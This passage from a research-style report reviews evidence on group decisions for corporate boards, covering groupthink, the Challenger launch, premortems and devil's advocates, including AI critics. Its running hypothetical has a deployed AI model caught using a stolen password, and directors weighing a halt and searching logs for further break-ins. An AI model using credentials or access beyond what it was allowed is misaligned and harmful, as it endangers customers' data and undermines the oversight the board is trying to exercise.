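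Part of the trouble may be that researchers use "threat" for very different things, from an embarrassing video to the loss of a company. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) found that management researchers often invoke threat rigidity without following its assumptions, and have done little to develop it in over forty years. They called for research on which threats produce rigid responses and when rigidity is appropriate. Until somebody does that research, a board can reasonably treat the theory as a warning, but the theory is a poor basis for predicting how the board will act.

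Time pressure doesn't always make a group's decisions worse. Kelly and Karau (1999) found that hurried groups tended to solve a hidden profile better than groups with plenty of time. *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002) called this result unexpected and set out to explain it. In an experiment reported in a dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, groups chose between two drugs, and the facts members first received favoured the wrong one either mildly or strongly. The results suggest that time pressure leads to worse decisions only when those facts strongly favour the wrong choice. Perhaps a hurried group concentrates on whatever seems most useful for finishing, which is the facts if members are undecided and the option they already favour if they agree.

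The worst combination for a board would therefore be a deadline and early agreement. Directors who all favour the same option an hour before a launch have more reason to order a short pause than directors who are still arguing, even though they will feel less need for one. The same dissertation also found that groups decided better when the researchers labelled the facts that only one member had. A board secretary could easily do something similar by marking which items in the board papers came from only one director or one source.

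### Groupthink's weak record

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed the idea of groupthink in 1972 to explain why capable advisers had approved disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In his account, a close-knit group is likely to seek agreement too eagerly when it is cut off from outsiders, lacks a methodical way of deciding and has a leader who promotes a favourite option. He later added two more conditions, stress and similar views among members. He argued that members of such a group censor their own doubts, shield the leader from bad news and come to think they cannot fail, so they consider few options, ignore risks and make no plans for failure.

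Janis built the theory from historical cases, choosing failures that seemed to show groupthink and contrasting them with successes such as the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe after the Second World War. A researcher who already knows how a decision turned out may find closed minds in failures and careful thought in successes. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, describes the most rigorous attempt to deal with this problem, in which Tetlock and colleagues scored ten cases on a standard set of descriptions of group behaviour. They agreed with Janis on which of his cases showed groupthink. Faults in the group's structure and procedures predicted it, but closeness among members and a stressful situation did not.

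The laboratory evidence for groupthink is weaker. In the 11 studies Esser reviewed, closeness, which Janis considered the most important cause, had little or no effect on the symptoms, and in three of them the members of close groups censored themselves less. A separate analysis of nine experiments found no overall link between closeness and the quality of decisions. Turner and Pratkanis concluded that no research had supported the whole chain from causes to symptoms to bad decisions, and that few experiments had produced the bad decisions. In one that did, researchers told groups that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Close groups under this threat decided badly, but so did loosely connected groups without it. The threatened groups did better if the researchers gave them an excuse for failure in advance.

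*Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that, after almost 40 years, researchers had adequately tested only a few of the groupthink model's 24 variables.

The claim about directive leaders has held up better than the rest of groupthink theory. Groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts in some experiments and proposed fewer solutions in others. In one study that Esser reviewed, groups tended to adopt a solution their leader had announced early, even though members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. These findings give a board more reason to ask its chair to speak last than to worry about friendships among its directors.

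### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, a group of 34 engineers and managers discussed by telephone whether the space shuttle *Challenger* should launch the next morning. Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, joined from Utah, and NASA staff joined from Alabama and Florida. Forecasters expected freezing weather. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the burning gas. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch.

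In an ordinary review, NASA expected a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Before the Challenger launch, NASA managers instead challenged the evidence for waiting. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer in Alabama, said that Thiokol's recommendation to wait appalled him, though he would not launch against the company's advice. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, later told the presidential commission that investigated the accident that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that a launch was unsafe. He could not prove it, because hot gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 53°F but also on one at 75°F, and he had no figures when NASA asked him to quantify his concern.

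Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had supported waiting, but he changed his mind. The four managers agreed to launch and did not ask the engineers to vote.

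The managers received no new test results in those thirty minutes, but the group making the decision changed, and so did the amount of proof it required to delay the launch. Thiokol then told NASA that its evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody in Utah spoke. The officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

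Many writers have called this groupthink. Esser and Lindoerfer found 88 statements in the commission's report that were relevant to the theory, with twice as many supporting it as contradicting it. But the commission wrote its report to explain a disaster, so it naturally focused on what had gone wrong. Esser describes two other analyses of the same report, which disagree. One found all eight of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, while the other found five and did not find that the managers had thought themselves invulnerable.

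The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). For years, engineers had found unexpected damage to the seals after flights, studied it, judged the risk acceptable and approved the next launch. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Throughout, the engineers and managers had followed NASA's rules, which favoured numbers over intuition. That night they applied their usual standards to Boisjoly's evidence and found it weak.

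The groupthink account holds that people at the meeting hid their doubts to preserve agreement. In Vaughan's account, the engineers argued openly for hours and lost because their evidence didn't meet a standard of proof that they and everyone else shared. Vaughan's account fits the first part of the evening much better, since the participants were spread over three sites and had no group harmony to preserve. The silence at the end looks more like what Janis described, but it followed a senior manager's pressure on Lund. The effect of a directive leader is the part of groupthink theory that has good experimental support.

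The two accounts call for different remedies. A friendlier meeting would not have helped Boisjoly if he still had to prove that the launch would fail. Under the threshold described earlier in this report, he only needed to show that the risk justified waiting for warmer weather, since a delay would have done very little harm compared with the loss of a shuttle and its crew. Even if its meetings are friendly, a board repeats NASA's mistake when it asks its safety staff to prove that a model is dangerous.

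Better evidence was also available. Thiokol's charts showed temperatures only for flights with damaged seals. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 300 times. Everyone was looking at the same incomplete chart and no single person held the answer, so this wasn't quite a hidden profile. Directors who receive a list of a model's failures should likewise ask how often the model behaved well under the same conditions.

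### From students to directors

Most participants in these experiments were students who would never see each other again. In the pilot experiment, a right answer earned them a chance to win a voucher for a music CD. But low stakes alone probably don't explain the failures. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid group members according to their choice and gave them the same reasons to want the best option, and groups still tended to choose the inferior one.

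Real directors have some advantages over the students. They can consult their papers, which the students had to hand back, and they can adjourn, call a witness or hire an adviser. But their task is harder in other ways. The students knew that a best answer existed and that each of them held part of it, while a board considering a halt may not know that it is missing information. Directors may also have a chief executive in the room who wants a particular answer, which the students did not.

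Training and real responsibility do not remove the tendency to defer. Driskell and Salas cite a flight simulator study in which captains pretended to become partly incapacitated during the final approach to landing. A quarter of the flights crashed because the first officer did not take control. This situation is more like a boardroom than a checkerboard test is, because the first officers had the skill and authority to act but only seconds to realise that they should.

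Researchers have rarely been allowed to watch boards in a crisis, so the field evidence comes mostly from surveys. In *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards and Firms' Strategic Persistence in Response to Low Firm Performance*, Westphal and Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors of medium-sized American companies. Directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their worries about the company's strategy. When they did, they were less likely to raise those worries, and struggling companies were more likely to keep the same strategy.

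A chair could correct this by asking the directors privately about their concerns before the meeting, then sharing those concerns and the facts behind them without names. It would be safer to leave the count of votes until the end, because directors who learn how their colleagues intend to vote may stop examining the facts, as the students did when they heard one another's preferences.

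## Premortems

In a premortem, the members of a group assume that their plan has already failed, and each writes down why. This makes finding fault with the plan everyone's job, so the chair doesn't have to depend on directors to admit that they have worries.

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for project teams. Klein (2007) argued in *Performing a Project Premortem* that projects often fail because people keep their reservations to themselves during planning. McDermott (2023) saw Klein demonstrate this at a class in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the workshop's agenda, then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, though McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events.

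### How to run one

Klein's procedure begins once the team has heard the plan:

1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes everyone writes alone, listing every reason for the failure they can think of, especially those they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
3. The leader asks each person in turn for one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
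4. The project manager later goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

One of Klein's examples resembles a hidden profile. A team was preparing software for military planners, and one member had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting. In the premortem, he said the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops planners used in the field. The developers had already built a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein picked this case because it went well, so a board can't infer from it how often the method works.

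*Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide from EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, suggests inviting a "wild card", a person with broad experience who isn't on the project team. Participants write in silence for up to 20 minutes. Once the list is on the wall, each person puts stickers on the three risks that worry them most. A board should probably also change the order of speaking so that the chief executive, who takes the place of Klein's project manager, goes last.

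In a risk review, a team considers what might go wrong, and a confident team can conclude that very little might. In a premortem, the team assumes the failure has happened and looks only for its causes. This produces no probabilities, so a premortem can't replace the review. In scenario planning, a team works forwards from the present to several possible futures, some of them good. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes a technique closer to the premortem, the fishbone method, in which a group works backwards from an unwanted event and arranges its causes on a diagram shaped like a fish's skeleton. The diagram sometimes only organises what the group already knew.

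### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein based the method on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. He wrote that 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that this "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

In *The premortem*, Collins describes a study by Mitchell and her colleagues in which people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of these reasons, so the study doesn't show that imagining an event as certain helps people identify reasons correctly.

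Suppose a director lists 13 reasons instead of ten. If the three extra reasons are far-fetched, the board has more to read and is no better prepared. To show that people identified reasons correctly, the researchers would have needed events whose real causes they knew. Others have nevertheless cited the figure as a measure of skill. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as a gain in the "ability to identify" reasons, and EFCOG describes it as a gain of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

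Treating the failure as certain probably matters more than imagining it from a future date. Fischhoff (1975) mentioned five experiments in which setting an outcome in the past rather than the future didn't change how likely people thought it was. This evidence is only indirect, because the experiments measured perceived likelihood and not the number of reasons people gave. But it suggests that a chair should state as a fact that the plan has failed, and not just ask directors to picture themselves a year from now.

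### Effects on confidence

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students judge a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after the premortem as after either list, according to Collins. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. A board that ends its session by discussing remedies might therefore feel reassured before anyone has checked whether the remedies work.

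In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a plan in which their university told everyone to change their email passwords within five days of a possible security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure. In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group, and the researchers found no difference in confidence. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the result is mildly encouraging for a director who must do the exercise alone to keep a decision secret.

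None of these students found out whether the plan would have worked, so nobody knows whether their confidence became more accurate or merely lower. If a board only wants to lower its confidence, brief training is quicker. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested about 2,000 national security officials, who resemble directors more than students do, and found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

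### Effects on plans and actions

The best evidence that premortems produce better reasons, not just more of them, comes from an experiment with experienced professionals. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared premortems with brainstorming. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unforeseen problems had occurred.

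A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed more effective changes, and spotted more of the problems that had arisen unexpectedly in the real project.

However, there were only about 20 teams, and the premortem differs from brainstorming in more than one way. In Klein's version, people write alone before they speak. Keysor and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people produce fewer unique ideas when they brainstorm together than separately. Much of the premortem's advantage might therefore come from silent writing rather than from imagining a failure.

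Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared premortems with imagining a worst case, which came closer to isolating the effect of certainty. When 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons.

*Premortem light* (2016) reports a field experiment at the same university that measured how well people carried out their plans. In it, 48 officer cadets worked in small teams on six unfamiliar outdoor challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer overall. The results held when the sample grew to 52 cadets. But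 the cadets carried out their own plans within minutes and could see at once what was going wrong, whereas directors depend on managers to carry out a decision and may wait months for the result.

EFCOG's guide offers the largest record from real organisations. It covers 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, which produced 1,232 risks, or about 32 per three-hour session. Of the 425 risks that project teams kept in their formal registers, 74% came from premortems and the rest from later reviews. However, the premortems came first, so the reviews could add only risks they had missed, and any reasonable method used first might have done as well. The guide also doesn't compare the outcomes of these projects with those of others.

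*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer) reports the largest set of experiments on premortems, which also casts the most doubt on them. The 2,345 participants, recruited online, took part in a pilot or one of three studies with designs registered in advance. In the three studies, 937 people predicted basketball results, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set health goals. The 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. Some participants imagined that they had done badly, while others imagined doing well, imagined an unspecified result or did no exercise. Those who imagined a result listed at least two reasons for it. All of them then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction.

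The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure blamed it more on things they couldn't control, such as the weather or bad luck, and they were no more likely to do anything about it.

Luck decides many basketball games, so some of these people may have been right to blame it. They also worked alone, without a leader to make changes based on their reasons. In an unpublished 2019 manuscript, Klein and two colleagues had already complained that Wall Street misused the method. Gandhi (2023) listed a final field experiment as still in progress, and Gandhi called the premortem "popular yet untested" in a talk that year.

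Directors could blame a failure on many outsiders, including reckless rivals, the press and the government. Savannah River's practice may help, because teams there had to propose a response to every risk they listed. In 19 projects, they classed only 6% of the risks from premortems as force majeure, meaning events beyond anyone's control. That figure can't be fairly compared with results from people predicting basketball, but a board can easily ask for a response to each risk.

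### Why one premortem can mislead a board

Premortems lower confidence and usually produce more reasons, but nobody has shown that they lead boards to better decisions. They could even lead to a worse one if the directors examine only one option. Suppose they give a halt a 75% chance of turning out well and continuing a 65% chance, and that a premortem takes 15 or 20 points off whichever option they examine:

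| Option | Before | After a premortem on the halt | After a premortem on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Continue | 65% | 65% | 45% |

The directors would continue after one premortem and halt after two, even though they had learned nothing about the model from either. The first drop in confidence would be useful evidence only if premortems lowered confidence more for bad plans than for good ones, and the experiments on confidence did not compare the two.

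Fischhoff found that people who had learned how an event turned out overestimated what they would have known without being told, and were unaware of doing so. Directors in a premortem know that the failure is imaginary, but explaining it in detail may still make it seem more likely than it is, and they may not notice the effect.

Whoever decides which option counts as the plan therefore has some power over the result. When managers propose a release, a premortem on the release favours caution. When a safety committee proposes a halt, a chief executive who suggests a premortem on it will sound prudent and may talk the board out of halting. Before the *Challenger* launch, a premortem on launching in the cold would have let Roger Boisjoly explain his concerns, whereas he would have had more objections to disprove if the premortem had been on delaying.

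*When deciding creates overconfidence* (Boyle, Russo and Kim, 2025) found that people distort information while they are still making up their minds, and that this makes them overconfident. Directors should therefore do both premortems before anyone says how they intend to vote.

The length of the list is also a poor guide to the danger. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list three or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing in an exam. The effect of listing them depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on what they were about. A director who struggles to fill a page with reasons for failure may decide that failure is unlikely, so the chair shouldn't set a quota of reasons.

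### Two premortems on one decision

The four board directors in the earlier example, who each had two reasons to halt a model, have now pooled their facts. A customer caught the model using a stolen password, and the safety tests covered an earlier version of it. The head of security wants to withdraw the model for two weeks, while the chief executive wants to keep it running during repairs.

The chair invites the head of security and one outsider to join the directors, and gives everyone two statements. The first is "A year has passed. We halted the model, and we all regret it." The second is the same, except that the board let the model continue. Half the group starts with each statement, and everyone writes for ten minutes before switching. Nobody has to play the critic, as a devil's advocate does, because everyone argues against both options. The group then turns its most worrying reasons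 into checks and gives each one an owner:

| Imagined decision | Reason for regret | Check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | The customer had misread its records, and the model never used a stolen password | Reconstruct the event from the company's own logs | Head of security |
| Halted | A hospital lost the model overnight and had no substitute | Find customers for whom a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, and arrange cover | Head of customer support |
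| Halted | Customers moved to a rival's model with the same fault | Run the same test on rival models | Outside evaluator |
| Halted | Two weeks became six months because nobody had agreed what would end the halt | Draft conditions for restarting | Director A |
| Continued | The model had used other passwords, and nobody had looked | Search all the model's logs for similar events | Head of security |
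| Continued | The repair passed the old tests but failed in use | Test the repaired version on new cases | Head of testing |
| Continued | More incidents followed, and managers rated them as minor | Report every such incident to the directors as well as the chief executive | Head of incident response |
| Continued | A big customer was always about to launch something, so no week seemed right for stopping | Set a date for the next decision | Chair |

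Some checks matter much more than others because they could change the decision, so the directors shouldn't decide by counting the reasons on each side. The log searches come first, since they could reveal either a false alarm or a string of break-ins. The test of rival models helps the board estimate how much of the risk a halt would remove, and the list of vulnerable customers helps it estimate the harm a halt would cause. The draft conditions for restarting could become a rule that binds the board in advance.

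The lists also show which mistakes the company could repair, such as cutting off service to a hospital, and which it couldn't, such as letting data be stolen. The directors might therefore withdraw the model from everyone except the hospitals for 48 hours, and vote again when the owners report.

One director has written that the government banned the model after an accident at another company. The board can't prevent another company's accident, so the chair asks what it could have done to protect its own company. The director answers that the board could have told the regulator about the stolen password before a newspaper did. This becomes a ninth check, and the company's lawyer takes responsibility for it.

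Researchers have not tested this two-sided version on boards. The best argument for it is that explaining how things could have turned out differently can reduce the bias that comes from explaining only one outcome.

### Written records and AI models

Directors may be reluctant to put their fears in writing. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) recommended the method for US national security planning. Between 2002 and 2007, Miller led an outside team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts, and the team learned something new from every premortem. But he and Rosenblum worried that a plan's opponents would use the results against it, that someone would leak them, or that participants would weaken the plan by trying to remove every risk, so they worked with a small trusted group and kept no written record.

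A board can't safely run a premortem without keeping a record. The people assigned to follow-up checks may forget them, and the directors will struggle to show a court that they took a warning seriously. But a list of foreseen disasters that nobody acted on would hurt them even more in court. The minutes could record each check, who is responsible for it and its result, without saying who raised the concern. The directors should agree on this with their lawyer before the session, because destroying notes afterwards could look like hiding evidence.

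A board that can't risk telling its staff might ask an AI model to write the premortem, but *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. The researchers asked models to name in advance the factual questions their forecasts would depend on, for 59 college basketball games and 15 events such as a possible airline bankruptcy. They then had the models forecast each event repeatedly and looked for the questions on which those forecasts disagreed. The two sets of questions matched less often than they would have if shuffled at random.

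Most of the models were small, and none was judging a company's plan. But the result suggests that a single list of risks from a model may leave out the assumptions its advice depends on. Reber and colleagues recommend generating many answers and comparing them. A board could ask a model 20 separate times whether to halt, then have a person investigate the facts on which the answers differ.

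## Devil's advocates and real dissent

In a premortem, everyone spends a few minutes arguing against the plan. A board can instead assign one member, called a devil's advocate, to argue against the group's preferred option throughout the discussion, whatever that member believes. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also propose a rival plan based on different assumptions. Authentic dissent is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. A chair can assign a devil's advocate at any meeting, but authentic dissent requires finding someone who already disagrees.

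The Catholic Church created the role of devil's advocate in 1587, when it began appointing someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. It dropped the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, one of her fiercest real critics, and then decided that his argument was irrelevant. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), and suspects that hearing Hitchens still made the Church examine its evidence more carefully. She has argued for years that an assigned critic can't have this effect, but other researchers have found that assigned critics improve decisions.

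### Evidence that an assigned critic helps

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published the best-known comparison of consensus, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in 1986. Some groups recommended a business strategy by discussing it until they agreed. Others used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry. In both methods, half the group usually writes a recommendation and lists its assumptions. The other half then attacks it in devil's advocacy, or writes a counter-plan in dialectical inquiry. Both methods led to better recommendations and better assumptions than ordinary discussion. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more willing to work together again.

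*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. If a board of five split in half to use either method, each side would have two or three directors, who could support one another in a way that a single advocate can't.

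Schwenk combined the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that individuals made better judgements after exposure to a devil's advocate than without it. Because the finding is about individuals, it supports giving each director a written critique to read alone. It is weaker evidence about what happens when directors argue with a colleague in a meeting.

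*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports the experiment closest to a board's problem. Groups tried to solve a murder mystery in which each member held a clue that the others lacked. In some groups, one member was told to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently (Roberto, 2012, *Devil's Advocates*). These groups made better decisions than groups that discussed the mystery freely.

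The researchers did not observe the advocates at work, so it isn't clear what helped. An advocate who keeps asking questions may draw out facts that nobody has mentioned, even if nobody is persuaded that the group's favourite suspect is innocent. Roberto added that in his other research, advocates did better when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticised existing ones.

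Groups with an advocate also had more personal friction, which Waddell and colleagues warned could make a good decision harder to carry out. They recommended the method only for teams already used to constructive criticism. They also thought the benefit might shrink when the shared facts pointed more strongly to the wrong answer, which is when a board would need it most. Friction also occurs outside student groups and role-play. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) studied real top management teams and found that conflict had contradictory effects on decision quality, consensus and how well members accepted the result.

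### Evidence that people discount a role

In two experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and her colleagues kept the critic's arguments the same and varied only whether the critic seemed sincere. In the first, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands, each $75,000 wide. Everyone privately favoured less than $150,000.

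The messages each person received were in fact preprogrammed. Two of the other members appeared to agree with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for one after the experimenter asked them to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

People who faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. People who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position than people who faced the dissenter. Nemeth concludes that the advocate helped them convince themselves that they had been right. However, because the comparison she describes is with a sincere dissenter, it doesn't establish that an advocate leaves people more one-sided than having no critic.

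The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a more believable advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the researchers typed the critic's lines from a script. The accomplice played either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, or one known to believe it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

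Authentic dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three versions of the devil's advocate, whose results did not differ from one another. The benefit disappeared when the experimenter asked someone to play the advocate, even if everyone knew she believed what she was saying. Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone playing a role because they can't change that person's mind.

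Neither experiment's task had a correct answer, so neither experiment showed that authentic dissent leads to better decisions. The dissenters were also following a script, so the effect came from participants' belief in the dissenters' sincerity. The script may have made the devil's advocates more effective than they would be in a real group, because it kept them from giving up easily. A real advocate has little to gain from winning, as Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams* points out, and may let the others refute an unpopular argument.

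### When the group already disagrees

Two German experiments compared assigned criticism with real disagreement and combined them. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, recruited 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, who are more like directors than most study participants are. After finding out which option each person favoured, they formed groups of three in which either everyone agreed or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate.

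The researchers measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they favoured. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than a devil's advocate did, partly because of how it affected the group's confidence. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) reviewed their own experiments, which used groups of two to seven people, and found that an advocate does reduce the bias, but less than real disagreement does.

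Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used a similar design to study escalation of commitment, which means investing more in a failing course of action because of what has already been invested. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups whose members disagreed at the start and that also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the advocate made it easier for the member who already had doubts to keep voicing them, although the experiment did not establish why the combination worked. Less escalation is not always wiser, since a project that has lost money may still be worth finishing.

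The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared the critic with different things and measured different outcomes:

| Experiment | Assigned critic compared with | Outcome measured | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan | Discussion until members agreed | Quality of recommendations and assumptions | Assigned critic |
| Waddell and colleagues | Free discussion | Quality of the decision in a mystery with a right answer | Assigned critic |
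| Nemeth's compensation case | Sincere dissenter | Number and balance of each person's thoughts | Sincere dissenter |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Sincere dissenter | Number and quality of solutions | Sincere dissenter |
| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | Real disagreement | One-sided search for information | Real disagreement |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues | No critic, with and without real disagreement | Escalation over several decisions | Critic and disagreement together |

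An assigned critic is usually better than no critic, and a real dissenter is better than an assigned one. Researchers still disagree about whether an advocate can make a group that already agrees even more sure of itself. Nemeth's first experiment suggests that it might, while the German research on information-seeking suggests otherwise. A chair who uses an advocate should therefore not count the advocate's failure to persuade anyone as evidence for the plan.

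### AI systems as critics

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that having one member always in opposition is hard on a team, and that devil's advocates struggle to argue points they don't believe. Researchers have therefore given the role to AI models. The paper describes a 2024 experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under the right conditions.

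In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested an AI critic in groups with unequal power. They put 48 Korean participants into 12 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors had reasons to prefer a safe option, and the junior had reasons to prefer a bold one. The seniors also decided whether the junior would get a bonus. In an online chat, each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire, once with the AI and once without it. The AI posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

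With the AI, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Participants did not feel significantly safer speaking up. The choices had no right answer, so the experiment measured how participants felt about their decisions rather than how good the decisions were. One senior found the AI useful as a trigger at first but increasingly ignored it.

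The same team added a second kind of AI critic in a larger experiment with 96 people in 24 groups (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*). With this critic, the junior could privately send the AI an objection, which the AI rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. Several of the juniors' average scores match those in the 2025 study, so the larger study probably includes the earlier groups and shouldn't count as an independent replication.

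The private channel was meant to protect the juniors, but their sense of safety fell from 4.25 without AI to 3.17 with the channel. They watched colleagues ignore their arguments and could not step in to defend them as their own. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Across the experiment, final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. These results fit Nemeth's view that people give an argument more weight when they know somebody holds it. A director who disagrees should therefore speak in his or her own name where possible, rather than rely on a chatbot to make the objection.

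*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the quality of decisions. In the experiment, 138 groups of three strangers had to choose the best of three candidates for a university job by talking in an online chat. Each person saw six facts about each candidate, including two that nobody else in the group saw. Each person's facts pointed to a different candidate. An AI model read the conversation and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. It did not know the facts about the candidates.

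Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) agreed on the best candidate. With it, 26 of 46 (57%) did, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to everyone, groups also mentioned more of the unshared facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without it.

Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the devil's advocate, because most groups also received summaries and prompts. The scoring makes this harder to judge, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. The AI may have helped some groups agree on an answer they had already found. The groups also started with real disagreement, since each member had facts favouring a different candidate. The AI may have helped them use that disagreement, which is different from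 creating doubt in a board whose members all agree.

A board could still use an AI model to list the points raised so far and the directors who have not spoken. It should do this in front of everyone, because participants in the experiment preferred a shared assistant to private ones. If the decision is whether to halt a model, the assistant should not be that model or a closely related one, and the directors should know which company staff can read the conversation.

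### Finding disagreement before the meeting

The chair first needs to know whether the directors disagree. In the two German experiments, participants gave their views privately before any discussion, and directors can do the same. Each director could write down how likely serious harm is, which facts matter most and what would change their mind. The chair would then circulate the facts but not the estimates, so that the estimates don't influence how others read the facts. Asking for an estimate instead of a vote may make it easier for a director to change position later without seeming to back down.

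If the estimates differ widely, the board already has real dissent and doesn't need to invent it. The chair can ask the director who disagrees most to speak early and at length, and ask a second director to help develop the argument. Greitemeyer's results give some support for pairing a real critic with an assigned one.

If the estimates are all close together, the chair should invite someone from outside the board who disagrees. If the directors lean towards releasing a model, the guest might be a researcher who has argued publicly that such models are too dangerous, and if they lean towards a halt, it should be someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Business Standard recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead of appointing artificial dissenters. In the pilot experiment described earlier, groups did best when the member who disagreed was also right. The guest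 therefore needs to know the subject and see the test results, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, or the directors will find the criticism easy to dismiss.

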